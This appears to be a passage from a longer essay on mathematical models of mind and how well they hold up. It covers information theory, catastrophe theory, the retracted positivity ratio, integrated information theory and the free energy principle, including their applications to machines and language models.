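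Hayes's experiment on memory met that standard, but much other work didn't. Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016) reproduces a 1961 passage in which the engineer John Pierce complained that much of what he had read on the subject only attached new terms to old and vague ideas. But Noll also quotes a later remark by Pierce that the nonsense people had written about information theory didn't make the theory itself nonsense.

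In 2003 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who had attended the early seminars on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked why so little had come of it in psychology. One of his answers, which he took from Laming, concerns channel capacity. In Shannon's theory, a sender reaches the capacity of a channel by encoding long strings of signals together. An experimenter who plays one tone and waits for an answer doesn't do this, so the ceiling in Pollack's data is not quite the quantity in Shannon's theorem, although both have the same name and unit.

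Luce gave more weight to the fact that information theory treats the alternatives as interchangeable. One listener might hear four equally likely tones, be unable to distinguish the two lowest from each other or the two highest from each other, and so guess within each pair. Another might confuse the lowest tone with the highest, and the two middle tones with each other, and guess in the same way. Both transmit exactly one bit out of a possible two, so the measure doesn't distinguish them, though a psychologist would want to know why the second listener makes such strange mistakes.

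Real listeners are sensitive to structure of this kind. Luce and his colleagues had found that the response to a tone depends on the previous tone and response, strongly if the two tones are close together and hardly at all if they are far apart. Two possible stimuli leave little structure to ignore, and Luce pointed out that signal detection theory, which deals with cases such as "signal" and "no signal", had done well in psychology. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, which introduces a 2020 conference session on models of decision making, cites Luce on the further difficulty of connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the possible outcomes are for the person facing them.

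Some of the equations from this period are still in use. Fitts adapted the logarithm to aimed movements, such as moving a hand to a target of width $W$ at a distance $A$:

$$T = a + b\log_2 \frac{2A}{W}$$

Under Fitts's law, a target 2 cm wide and 20 cm away should take as long to reach as one 4 cm wide and 40 cm away. The law is still a subject of basic and applied research, and designers of computer interfaces treat Hick and Hyman's result as a fundamental law. As Xiong and Proctor recount, entropy proved an inadequate basis for a theory of human performance, but psychologists kept using its vocabulary. "Encoding" appears in four entries in their database for 1950 to 1956 and in 578 for 1956 to 1973, and by then psychologists were using the word without calculating any bits.

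Researchers have since returned to the mathematics in studies of decision making and language. *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* (UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, 2024), a talk on how people represent meaning, reopened Luce's argument.

### Catastrophe theory and the angry, frightened dog

Catastrophe theory entered psychology with far fewer measurements behind it than information theory had. The French mathematician René Thom had classified the ways gradual changes in a system's surroundings can make the system jump. His classification covers systems that always move downhill on a potential, and it describes them only near the point where jumps first become possible. It also treats two systems as equivalent if smoothly stretching the axes turns one into the other. When two factors control the system, the characteristic pattern is the cusp. The British mathematician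 Christopher Zeeman applied the cusp to subjects including stock markets and prison riots, and in 1976 he introduced it to readers of Scientific American with the example of a dog that is both angry and afraid.

Let $x$ stand for the dog's behaviour, from flight (negative) to attack (positive). The cusp has the potential

$$V(x) = \tfrac14 x^4 - \tfrac12 b x^2 - a x$$

and the dog settles at the bottom of a valley, where

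$$x^3 - bx - a = 0$$

In a simple version of the model, $a$ is rage minus fear, and $b$ is rage plus fear minus a threshold. If $b$ is negative, the potential has a single valley, and the dog's behaviour changes smoothly as rage increases relative to fear. If $b$ is positive, the potential can have two valleys with a ridge between them.

When $b = 3$, there are two valleys whenever $a$ lies between −2 and 2. A frightened dog with $a = -3$ is in full retreat at $x = -2.1$. As its rage grows relative to its fear, the valley shifts only a little, to −1.7 at $a = 0$ and −1 at $a = 2$. There the valley disappears and the dog jumps to $x = 2$, a full attack. If the dog then calms down, it keeps attacking until $a$ falls to −2, where it jumps back into retreat. This dependence on the direction in which $a$ changes is called hysteresis.

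In Zeeman's cusp model, a dog that is both very angry and very frightened may suddenly attack or suddenly run. The model also predicts that these two switches happen at different combinations of rage and fear, that the dog will rarely settle on anything in between, and that none of these effects occur when rage and fear are both low. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had observed that a dog shows rage by opening its mouth or baring its teeth, and fear by flattening its ears, which gave Zeeman possible measures of both. But Zeeman used the model as a qualitative picture and didn't fit it to measurements of dogs.

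Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked this practice in Nature in 1977, and at much greater length in Synthese in 1978. They argued that the behavioural models mostly restated what their authors already knew. The modeller knows that dogs suddenly attack, chooses a surface with a sudden jump, and then claims that the model explains the jump. Thom's theorem doesn't justify this claim, because nobody had shown that a dog's behaviour moves downhill on a potential, or that the pattern near one special point holds across the whole range of a dog's moods. They also objected to spurious measurement. Zeeman and his colleagues had modelled disturbances at Gartree prison in England with "tension" and "alienation" as the two control variables, and had taken both from prison records that might measure something else.

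The objection is decisive against a model whose only support is that behaviour jumps, because a simple threshold, at which the dog attacks as soon as rage exceeds fear, also produces a jump. Hysteresis would count against the threshold, which predicts that the dog switches at the same point in both directions. But a dog that is merely slow to change its mind would also switch late in both directions. An experimenter could test for this by changing the dog's situation more gradually. A delay caused by slowness should then almost disappear, while the cusp's gap between the two switching points should largely remain, unless random disturbances are strong enough to make the dog switch early. The smooth stretching that Thom's theorem allows makes the model harder to refute, because a qualitative cusp can leave the location of the switching points unspecified.

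The economist J. Barkley Rosser reassessed the controversy in 2007. He accepted that some of the criticisms were fair, including the one about the prison, but thought economists had abandoned the theory far more completely than those criticisms justified. One of Zeeman's models explained stock-market crashes by the share of traders who follow trends. Economists disliked it because they assumed traders form rational expectations, but in later decades many of them built their own models with trend-followers. Rosser's case is about economics and doesn't supply the missing measurements of dogs, but it does show that a field can drop a formalism for reasons that have little to do with data.

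Statisticians, meanwhile, worked out how to fit a cusp to data. From the late 1970s Loren Cobb added random disturbances to the equation, which turns the potential into a prediction of how often each behaviour should occur:

$$f(x) \propto e^{-V(x)} = \exp\left(ax + \tfrac12 bx^2 - \tfrac14 x^4\right)$$

With $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, there are two peaks, at about −1.7 and 1.7, and behaviour at either is nine and a half times as common as behaviour at zero. The threshold theory and a straight line make different predictions, so the data can now support one over the other.

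Stephen Guastello developed a popular method of testing for a cusp, in which researchers measure people twice and use a cubic equation in the first score to predict the change between the two. Ralph Alexander and colleagues criticised the method in 1992, and random numbers show the problem. If the two scores are unrelated, people with a high first score will mostly go down and people with a low one will mostly go up. The first score then accounts for half of the variation in the change even though there is no cusp, so a researcher who didn't know this baseline could mistake the good fit for evidence of one.

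In 2009 Raoul Grasman, Han van der Maas and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published software that fits Cobb's version of the cusp and two alternatives, a straight line and a steep S-shaped curve. The S-curve is the more useful comparison because it rises almost as abruptly as a cusp but allows only one typical behaviour for each setting of the controls. The software compares the three models using criteria such as AIC and BIC. With rage and fear as predictors, the cusp has eight free parameters and the straight line has four, so the cusp has the lower AIC only if its log-likelihood is more than 4 higher than the line's.

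One psychological use of the cusp has passed a test that it could easily have failed. In 2011, Gilles Dutilh, Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed that people under growing pressure to be quick switch from careful responding to guessing, whereas most theories of reaction times assume that they give up accuracy gradually. They derived from catastrophe theory that the switch should show hysteresis. When they gradually changed the rewards for speed and accuracy in one direction and then the other, participants did switch at different points in each. When a second experiment asked people to aim for something between guessing and accuracy, their reaction times fell into two clusters. The theory had ruled out the gradual trade-off that most rival theories predicted, and the experimenters controlled the rewards instead of inferring them from records.

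### The positivity ratio

During the 1990s Marcial Losada ran a laboratory at EDS, an American computer services company. Observers behind one-way mirrors watched 60 business teams of eight people hold meetings, and coded what members said as positive or negative, as concerned with themselves or with others, and as asking questions or arguing for a view. Losada sorted the teams into high, medium and low performers on business indicators. He also counted the strong correlations between members' behaviour over the meeting, which he called "nexi", and used the count to measure how connected a team was. High performers averaged about 32 nexi, medium performers 22 and low performers 18.

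In 1999 Losada described these meetings with equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \sigma(Y - X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = rX - Y - XZ, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = XY - bZ$$

$X$, $Y$ and $Z$ describe the fluid's motion and temperature differences, and $r$ roughly measures how strongly it tends to convect. In Losada's version, $X$ stood for asking versus arguing, $Y$ for others versus self, and $Z$ for the ratio of positive to negative remarks. The number of nexi replaced $r$. Losada ran the equations on a computer with $r$ at 32, 22 and 18, and presented the results as the paths of high-, medium- and low-performing teams. At $r = 32$, the path never repeats and traces the butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor.

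Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013) checked this work and its two sequels line by line in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*. They found no measured curves for $X$, $Y$ or $Z$ in any of the three papers, so nobody could compare the simulated meetings with the real ones. The simulation is also implausible. At $r = 32$, $Z$ swings repeatedly between about 10 and 50, which would mean up to 50 positive remarks for each negative one, whereas the average ratio in Losada's best teams was 5.6.

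In 2004 Losada and Emily Heaphy dealt with the mismatch by introducing a conversion. The Lorenz equations have two points of balance at which $Z = r - 1$. Losada and Heaphy subtracted 16, the value at which they had started $Z$ in the simulation, and divided by $b$, which was 8/3:

$$\text{positivity ratio} = (r - 1 - 16) \times \tfrac38$$

| Teams | Nexi | Measured ratio | Ratio from the formula |
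|---|---|---|---|
| High performance | 32 | 5.614 | 5.625 |
| Medium performance | 22 | 1.855 | 1.875 |
| Low performance | 18 | 0.363 | 0.375 |

The formula fits the three averages closely, but it is a straight line with two free parameters, so three points leave only one check. The averages pass it, which suggests that better-connected teams made relatively more positive remarks. They don't support the Lorenz equations, since many theories would give a straight line through three averages. Brown and colleagues also point out that the long-run behaviour of a simulation at $r = 32$ doesn't depend on its starting value, so the 16 doesn't belong in the formula.

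The formula gives impossible results just outside the range of Losada's data. A team with 16 nexi would have a ratio of −0.375, but a ratio of two counts can't be negative. Brown and colleagues infer that a nexus is a link from one team member to another, so a team of eight can have up to 56 nexi. On that reading, a team of two can have at most two nexi, which gives a ratio of −5.6.

Couples were nevertheless among the intended applications. Barbara Fredrickson, a leading researcher on positive emotions, joined Losada in 2005 to argue that individuals, couples and groups of any size flourish only above a certain positivity ratio. They located it where the Lorenz equations become chaotic, which happens when $r$ exceeds

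$$r_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\sigma(\sigma + b + 3)}{\sigma - b - 1}$$

With $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 8/3$, this is 24.7368. The conversion then gives

$$(24.7368 - 1 - 16) \times \tfrac38 = 2.9013$$

and Fredrickson and Losada presented 2.9013 as the ratio that separates people who flourish from people who languish.

None of the numbers in this calculation were measured in people. The meteorologist Barry Saltzman chose $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 8/3$ in 1962 to illustrate the behaviour of a fluid, and Lorenz kept them. Brown and colleagues show that $\sigma = 16$ produces a very similar butterfly and a critical ratio of 4.17. Starting the simulation at 15 instead of 16 would have changed the threshold from 2.90 to 3.28. Fredrickson and Losada also gave an upper limit of 11.6346, above which flourishing would stop because the chaos would stop. That limit corresponds to $r \approx 48$ under the same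 conversion, but the Lorenz equations continue to behave chaotically, with interruptions, until $r$ is at least about 200.

For their 2005 paper, Fredrickson and Losada gave 188 students a questionnaire to identify those who were flourishing, then had the students report their emotions every day for four weeks. In one of the two samples, the average positivity ratio was 3.2 among those who were flourishing and 2.3 among the rest. These averages lie on either side of 2.9, the tipping point in the theory, but also on either side of 2.5 and 3.1. A smooth relationship with no threshold would produce the same pattern. To find a tipping point, the researchers would have had to show that flourishing becomes abruptly more common near 2.9, and more so than at other ratios.

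By April 2013 the paper had 322 scholarly citations, and Fredrickson had promised in the subtitle of her popular book that a 3-to-1 ratio would change the reader's life. Why so many readers accepted the equations depends partly on how people respond to mathematics, which researchers have studied in experiments. Brown and colleagues focused on what would have justified the equations, and listed five conditions for applying differential equations to any natural or social system.

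| Condition | What Losada's 1999 paper offered |
|---|---|
| Define the variables precisely, and make sure they change smoothly over time | Three labels, but no measured curves |
| Give reasons why outside influences hardly matter | None |
| Give reasons why chance hardly matters | None |
| Give reasons why the rate of change depends only on the present state | None |
| Justify the particular equations and constants | Terms that match Lorenz's, and constants from an example about fluids |

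Losada never made clear whether $X$ and $Y$ were ratios or differences, and neither would work. Both variables take negative as well as positive values in the Lorenz equations, but a ratio of counts can't be negative. A difference can be, but if it is measured in remarks per minute, its size depends on the unit of time, and Lorenz's variables have no units. The fourth condition is a strange assumption about a business meeting, since it implies that what people said ten minutes ago has no effect except through the present mood. Losada justified a term of the third equation by saying that the interaction between $X$ and $Y$ "should be represented by the product XY". Other ways of combining them would have been just as reasonable, but they wouldn't have led to Lorenz's equations.

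The five conditions can be met without deriving a model from first principles. Brown and colleagues allow a researcher to define the variables properly, guess the equations by any means, and then collect data strong enough to show that the guess was right. Dutilh and colleagues used the cusp in roughly this way. This is also the fairest standard for a dynamical description of AI conversations, because nobody can yet derive the equations for them. Losada's work fell short of this standard too, because he published no curves to compare with the simulation.

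Fredrickson replied in American Psychologist, which had published both the original paper and the critique. She accepted that there was reason to question the mathematics and didn't defend the exact threshold, but she argued that other studies supported a link between higher positivity ratios and flourishing, at least within limits. The journal then issued a correction that withdrew the mathematical model and the predictions based on it, including both critical ratios. The correction left in place the student data and the finding that flourishing students had higher ratios.

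Several psychologists defended the wider project. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism*, answered five comments. They agreed in principle with one commenter, Guastello, that researchers can test nonlinear models against series of measurements over time. Raimo Hämäläinen and colleagues conceded that nobody had justified the use of the Lorenz equations, but said that Fredrickson and Losada's 2005 paper contained no clear mathematical errors. Brown and colleagues replied that, for example, Fredrickson and Losada had described medium-performing teams, with $r = 22$, as ending up in a repeating cycle, although the Lorenz equations settle to a constant state at that value.

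Another commenter, Vladimir Lefebvre, had built a new theory with Robert Schwartz to explain why the critical ratio is 3. Brown and colleagues answered that there was no evidence for a critical ratio of 3 or any other value, and significant evidence against one, so the theory explained something that doesn't exist. They have never disputed that a higher ratio usually goes with better outcomes. Carol Nickerson's comment limits even that claim by distinguishing differences between people from changes within one person. The students' data show that flourishing students reported relatively more positive emotion than the others, but a comparison between students can't show whether a particular student would begin to flourish by raising the ratio.

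## Integrated information theory and the free energy principle

The journal withdrew the positivity equations after eight years. Two other theories of mind, which use much more complex mathematics, are still used and disputed. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a formula for how conscious any physical system is. The free energy principle, mainly the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes anything that keeps itself in existence as if it were predicting its surroundings. Researchers have applied both theories to machines.

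### From axioms to phi

Tononi starts from experience rather than from the brain. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues list five properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience. An experience exists for whoever has it, is this experience and no other, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has parts that relate to one another. They then turn each "axiom" into a requirement on physical systems. For example, since an experience is a single whole, the parts of a conscious system must affect one another in a way that separate pieces couldn't reproduce. They call this translation an "inference to a good explanation", so a reader could accept the axioms and still reject the theory's formula.

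A machine with two units, A and B, illustrates the requirement. Each unit is on or off, and at each step it copies the other's last state, so the present state fixes the next one with certainty. Now cut the wire from A to B and feed B coin flips instead. The machine then reaches the same next state only half the time. In simplified form, the theory measures the loss as

$$\varphi = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q}$$

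where $p$ is the probability of the next state in the intact machine and $q$ is its probability after the cut. Here $p = 1$ and $q = \tfrac12$, so the loss is one bit. If A kept its own state instead of copying B, there would be no influence from B to A, and a cut in that direction would lose nothing. The theory looks for the cut that does least damage relative to its size, so a system in which influence runs only one way scores zero as a whole. The full calculation also covers past states and uses the smaller of the two results.

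This small phi determines which sets of units are conscious entities. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest value counts. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives an example in which six connected units score 0.15, but four of them score 0.27 on their own, so the four form an entity and the six don't. Capital phi, $\Phi$, is the entity's amount of consciousness. It adds up the irreducible causes and effects of every subset of the entity's units, and the overlaps among them. The total depends heavily on how the units are connected. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before, have a $\Phi$ of 7.65, while six units with a richer pattern of connections reach 11,452.

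### Why digital computers score almost nothing

Systems that do the same thing can have very different values of $\Phi$. Albantakis and colleagues compare three circuits that count eight coins and then open a gate. All three step through equivalent sequences of eight internal states. The first has a $\Phi$ of 21.0 and the second 3.6. In the third, one unit influences the other two but receives nothing back, so the circuit breaks up into three separate entities with hardly any $\Phi$.

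*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for a simple stored-program computer, and *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. The computer has 117 units, including a clock, data registers and a program, and takes eight updates to simulate each step of a four-unit system. The four units form a single entity with a high $\Phi$ for their number. The computer as a whole has a $\Phi$ of zero and splits into 24 fragments, none with a $\Phi$ above 6. The fragments stayed much the same when the researchers had the computer simulate a different system. Signals in such a computer pass through a few bottlenecks, where a cut does little damage. Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of this design could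 simulate any system and would still break into fragments.

According to IIT, nothing a chatbot says is evidence about whether it is conscious. $\Phi$ is calculated for the chips, not the program, so the same language model could have almost no $\Phi$ on an ordinary processor and much more on hardware wired like a brain. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, wrote that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even while faithfully simulating a human brain. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel nevertheless describes IIT as liberal about machines, because it grants some current systems a little consciousness and would let engineers design others with as much as they liked. The two descriptions are compatible because Tononi and Koch were writing about conventional computers and Schwitzgebel about what someone could build.

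### Phi has no value for a real brain

These are exact results about small model circuits. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has calculated $\Phi$ for an actual processor, a brain or any other real physical system. Computing time is one obstacle. Another is that the formula needs the probability of each next state given only the present one. In most descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula has no unique answer. The theory also requires the researcher to search every way of dividing matter into units and time into steps for the one that maximises $\Phi$, and nobody has worked out how to do that.

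Researchers who study patients therefore use substitutes, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index. An experimenter stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse, records the electrical response across the scalp and measures how varied it is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors use it to assess people with brain injuries. Marshall and colleagues say that only IIT predicted this before anyone measured it. Barrett and colleagues, who are more critical, agree that the index would hardly exist without some version of the theory.

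That is the best evidence IIT has, and it supports the idea that conscious brains combine variety with integration. It doesn't favor $\Phi$ over other formulas that combine the two, or IIT over rival theories that would also predict the result. Barrett and colleagues object to calling such measures approximations, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error. In simulated systems, changing one setting often raises some substitutes for $\Phi$ and lowers others. Marshall and colleagues, who support IIT, also say that the existing substitutes can't reliably test it. IIT therefore lacks a linking assumption that connects $\Phi$ to a measurement.

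### Aaronson's conscious grid

If nobody can measure $\Phi$ in a brain, one can still ask which simple systems have a lot of it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did this in 2014. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, considered a device that multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a fixed table of numbers. Each entry in the list can take $p$ values. With a suitable table, however one divides the device in two, each half of the output depends heavily on the other half of the input. Under the definition Aaronson used, an earlier one than today's, the result is

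$$\Phi = \frac{n}{2}\log_2 p$$

which is half of all the information in the device. With $n$ around $10^{14}$, it would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. DVD players do similar arithmetic to correct reading errors. Aaronson allowed that a large $\Phi$ might be necessary for consciousness but denied that it could be sufficient.

In a 14-page essay, Tononi accepted the consequence and went further, arguing that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson explains in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that $\Phi$ for such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, whereas for a single line of gates it stays tiny. Splitting a square grid of a million gates down the middle requires cutting about 1,000 links, but splitting a line requires cutting only one.

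Tononi argued that science has often overturned common sense and that a theory of consciousness should answer to facts about the brain. For example, the cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT attributes this to the cerebellum's division into separate modules. Tononi added that seeing a blank wall is a richly structured experience of points and distances, and that a grid could create this experience from within. Aaronson replied that we know what a word means from clear cases. If a new thermometer shows boiling water as colder than ice, we replace the thermometer. Aaronson also asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own, and argued that anyone who treats this as an established fact should treat a grid's lack of consciousness the same way.

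Barrett and colleagues offer a newer defence. They expect an inactive grid to have one experience, of empty space, when it is first assembled, and no more while it stays inactive, because it never changes state. They propose describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much the experience varies and how complex it is, and the grid scores close to zero on most of these. This makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but they conclude that it isn't clear what aspect of experience $\Phi$ captures, whereas Albantakis and colleagues define $\Phi$ as the quantity of consciousness.

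### The unfolding argument

Aaronson's objection relies on intuitions about grids. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, avoided them by asking what an experiment could show. Suppose a recurrent network, whose signals loop back, has 100 units and runs for 50 steps. An engineer can build a second network with 50 layers of 100 units, in which each layer computes one step and passes the result forward. The second network gives the same output for every input over that period, but it has no loops, so its $\Phi$ is zero. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) states the general result that a feedforward system with zero $\Phi$ can perfectly emulate any system with feedback.

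Experiments on consciousness depend on what participants report, by speaking or pressing a button. The two networks would give identical reports, including "I see a face", though IIT assigns experience to only one of them. In statistical terms, $\Phi$ isn't identifiable from behaviour. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories tying consciousness to causal structure are "either false or outside the realm of science".

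Defenders of IIT accept that behaviour can't settle the question but deny that this is a defect. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), consciousness is a matter of being, not doing, so functional tests could never be enough. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, defend using behaviour and brain activity as tools but object to treating them as all that a science of consciousness must explain. Marshall and colleagues propose testing the theory in healthy adults, who know that they are conscious, and then extending it to hard cases such as machines. Researchers can also look inside a brain, where loops are easy to tell from layers. *When philosophical nuance matters* adds that the argument uses a coarse notion of function, which ignores how a system arrives at its output.

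*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) argues that integrated information theory (IIT) separates experience from anything measurable, including reports of experience. But IIT's axioms come from such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory has reason to doubt those axioms.

Despite this argument, researchers can still find that some brain measure rises and falls with people's reports, as the perturbational index does. It is harder to show that $\Phi$ itself matters, and not something that usually accompanies it. The obvious test is to lower $\Phi$ while keeping everything else the same. If the person's reports don't change, a critic will count this against the theory, but a supporter can say that the experience faded and the reports became false. For a language model known only through its text, researchers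 don't even have a brain measure to compare with its reports.

### The Cogitate study

Despite these difficulties, supporters of IIT have agreed on what would count as a loss for them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results of Cogitate, a study that tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. On the workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Leading supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers registered the predictions and the criteria for passing in advance. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

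The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each and watched for occasional targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging and recorded the magnetic fields from brain activity in 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
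|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Passed: the back of the brain revealed category and orientation, and adding the front didn't help | Mixed: the front revealed category, but hardly any orientation |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Passed the agreed test, but information about orientation faded | Failed: the front didn't respond as predicted when the image vanished |
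| Which areas synchronise? | Failed: synchrony at the back was brief, not sustained | Failed on the agreed measure, though an exploratory one fitted |

IIT's second prediction passed only narrowly, since just 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image lasted. The evidence went against the workspace theory, because none of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the image appeared and one when it disappeared. The failure of IIT's third prediction is less certain, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas where the theory predicted synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues still regard this failure as the most direct challenge to IIT.

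Supporters of IIT expect $\Phi$ to peak at the back of the cortex because of the wiring there. The experiment tested predictions based on that expectation, without calculating $\Phi$. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and that theorists could respond to bad results by changing the location and keeping the core. A different brain region would then be the new linking assumption. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans for related experiments in mice and non-human primates.

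The first results became public in June 2023, and news coverage presented IIT as a leading theory that had done well. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment had tested only some peripheral claims, and that the theory's core has consequences, such as consciousness in inactive grids, that nobody can check. They also worried about its influence on decisions about coma patients and abortion. Many scientists who doubt the theory thought the label was wrong, and the two sides continued the argument in Nature Neuroscience in 2025. The theory's supporters had agreed to a test in advance and then co-signed a paper reporting that the theory failed part of it, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of pseudoscience. The letter was right, though, that the experiment tested only peripheral claims. The experiment left out $\Phi$,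 the part of the theory that its conclusions about computers come from.

### Surprise and the Markov blanket

Friston begins with the fact that living things keep to a small share of the states they could be in. A fish stays in water, and a human body stays near 37 °C. In the language of probability they avoid surprise, where the surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$. To calculate it, an organism would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can more easily work with a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, called variational free energy:

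$$F = -\ln p(o) + D$$

$D$ is zero or more, and measures how far the organism's guess about the causes is from the guess that Bayes's rule would give.

Suppose someone indoors hears tapping on the roof. The probability of rain is 20%, and the roof taps 90% of the time in rain and 10% of the time in dry weather. The probability of tapping is then 0.26, and its surprise is 1.35. If the listener still thinks rain is 20% likely, the free energy is 1.86. Bayes's rule puts rain at 69%, and adopting that figure lowers the free energy to 1.35. The listener can't lower it further by guessing better, but can by acting to change what they hear. Friston calls this combination of guessing and acting active inference.

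The free energy principle also uses the Markov blanket, a term from statistics for a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that anyone who knows the blanket's values learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. Friston uses it to define a thing as distinct from its surroundings, with a cell's membrane as the usual example. The principle states that if something with a blanket persists, its internal states will look as if they were minimising free energy, and so as if they were inferring what is outside.

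A chatbot also has a Markov blanket, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far. Once we know the text, knowing more about the user wouldn't help us predict those probabilities. The same is true of a spell-checker. Surprise can be just as easy to attribute to a system. In the version of the free energy principle that draws on physics, the surprise of a state is minus the logarithm of how often the system occupies it, so it only restates those frequencies, as does the potential defined in the same way.

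### A principle that no experiment could refute

Friston doesn't claim that an experiment could refute the free energy principle. In a 2018 interview, he compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, which nobody can falsify either, and said that one can only ask whether measurable systems conform to the free energy principle. Physicists get predictions from Hamilton's principle by specifying the energies of a particular system, and experiments then test that specification.

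The philosopher Mel Andrews made this defence more carefully in *The Math is Not the Territory* (2021). Andrews treats the principle as a mathematical structure that researchers interpret for each use. On this view, it is a category error to demand that the structure itself be falsifiable. But someone who accepts this defence can't also present the principle as a discovery about brains or cells, since no data went into it.

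In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is part of a statistical model and shows which variables the model's user can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the successful use of Pearl blankets can't establish that Friston blankets exist without further philosophical premises. Friston, Maxwell Ramstead and Dalton Sakthivadivel replied in 2022 that the charge of confusing map and territory is itself a mistake. They described the free energy principle as a scientist's map of systems that behave as if they had maps of their own. This reply defends the "as if" reading but gives no independent reason to believe that a given system has such a boundary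 or makes inferences.

Even if experiments can't test the free energy principle, its mathematics can contain errors. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that different papers define a Markov blanket in ways that aren't equivalent, and they gave a counterexample to the original central lemma. They didn't think this ruled out the general idea. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in 2021 by discussing the restrictions on how a system's states may influence one another.

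Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, then tested the principle on about the simplest systems it should cover, linear equations with random noise. They found that the required Markov blanket exists only in a narrow range of cases, which exclude the usual asymmetry between how an organism senses and how it acts. A physical barrier between a system and its environment isn't enough to create a blanket. Both sides can retain effects of past interactions that the barrier's current state doesn't record, so their states still carry information about each other. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports the same problem in two further models, including a pair of coupled Lorenz systems.

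Aguilera and colleagues also questioned the step from a system's behaviour to inference. The derivation treats the way an average state changes as the average of the ways individual states change, but these usually differ when a system's history matters. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted the results as accurate but denied that they undermine the principle. Conor Heins and Da Costa worked out when sparse connections produce a blanket and when they don't. In 2023 Friston and colleagues published a version based on whole histories instead of momentary states. That version helps with the clerk example, because the complete correspondence separates the two people. It also changes what a researcher must record to find a blanket.

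*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses another objection, that flames and organisms exchange matter with their surroundings and so have no fixed boundary. Its algorithm lets parts join or leave the blanket over time, and it correctly labelled the parts of a simulated burning fuse. Such a method can be wrong about a particular system, which makes it easier to test than the free energy principle.

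### Predictions from specific models

In 2023, Takuya Isomura, Karl Friston and colleagues tested a free-energy model on networks of rat cortical neurons grown in dishes. They stimulated the networks with mixtures of two hidden signals, and over time some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. The researchers fitted the model to activity from early in the training and used it to predict, with quantitative accuracy, how the connections would change later. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the learning, which was consistent with a change in the model's prior beliefs.

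These predictions were about held-out data and could have failed. They support the model of these cultures more than the principle behind it, because Isomura and Friston had already shown that a broad class of neural networks can be redescribed as minimising free energy. If the predictions had failed, the researchers would have needed a different model but could have kept the principle. Comparing the model with an ordinary learning rule that predicts the same changes without the concept of belief would show how much the vocabulary of inference adds.

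### Applications to language models

Work that applies IIT to language models has had to use a different system or a different formula from the one the theory specifies. In 2025 Jingkai Li calculated versions of $\Phi$ from the internal representations of models that had read questions about other people's beliefs. Li compared the results with a measure unrelated to consciousness and found no statistically significant sign of consciousness. An exact calculation is feasible only for a few units, so thousands of activation values must first be reduced to a handful. Even a high score would have described the representations rather than the chips, to which the theory applies.

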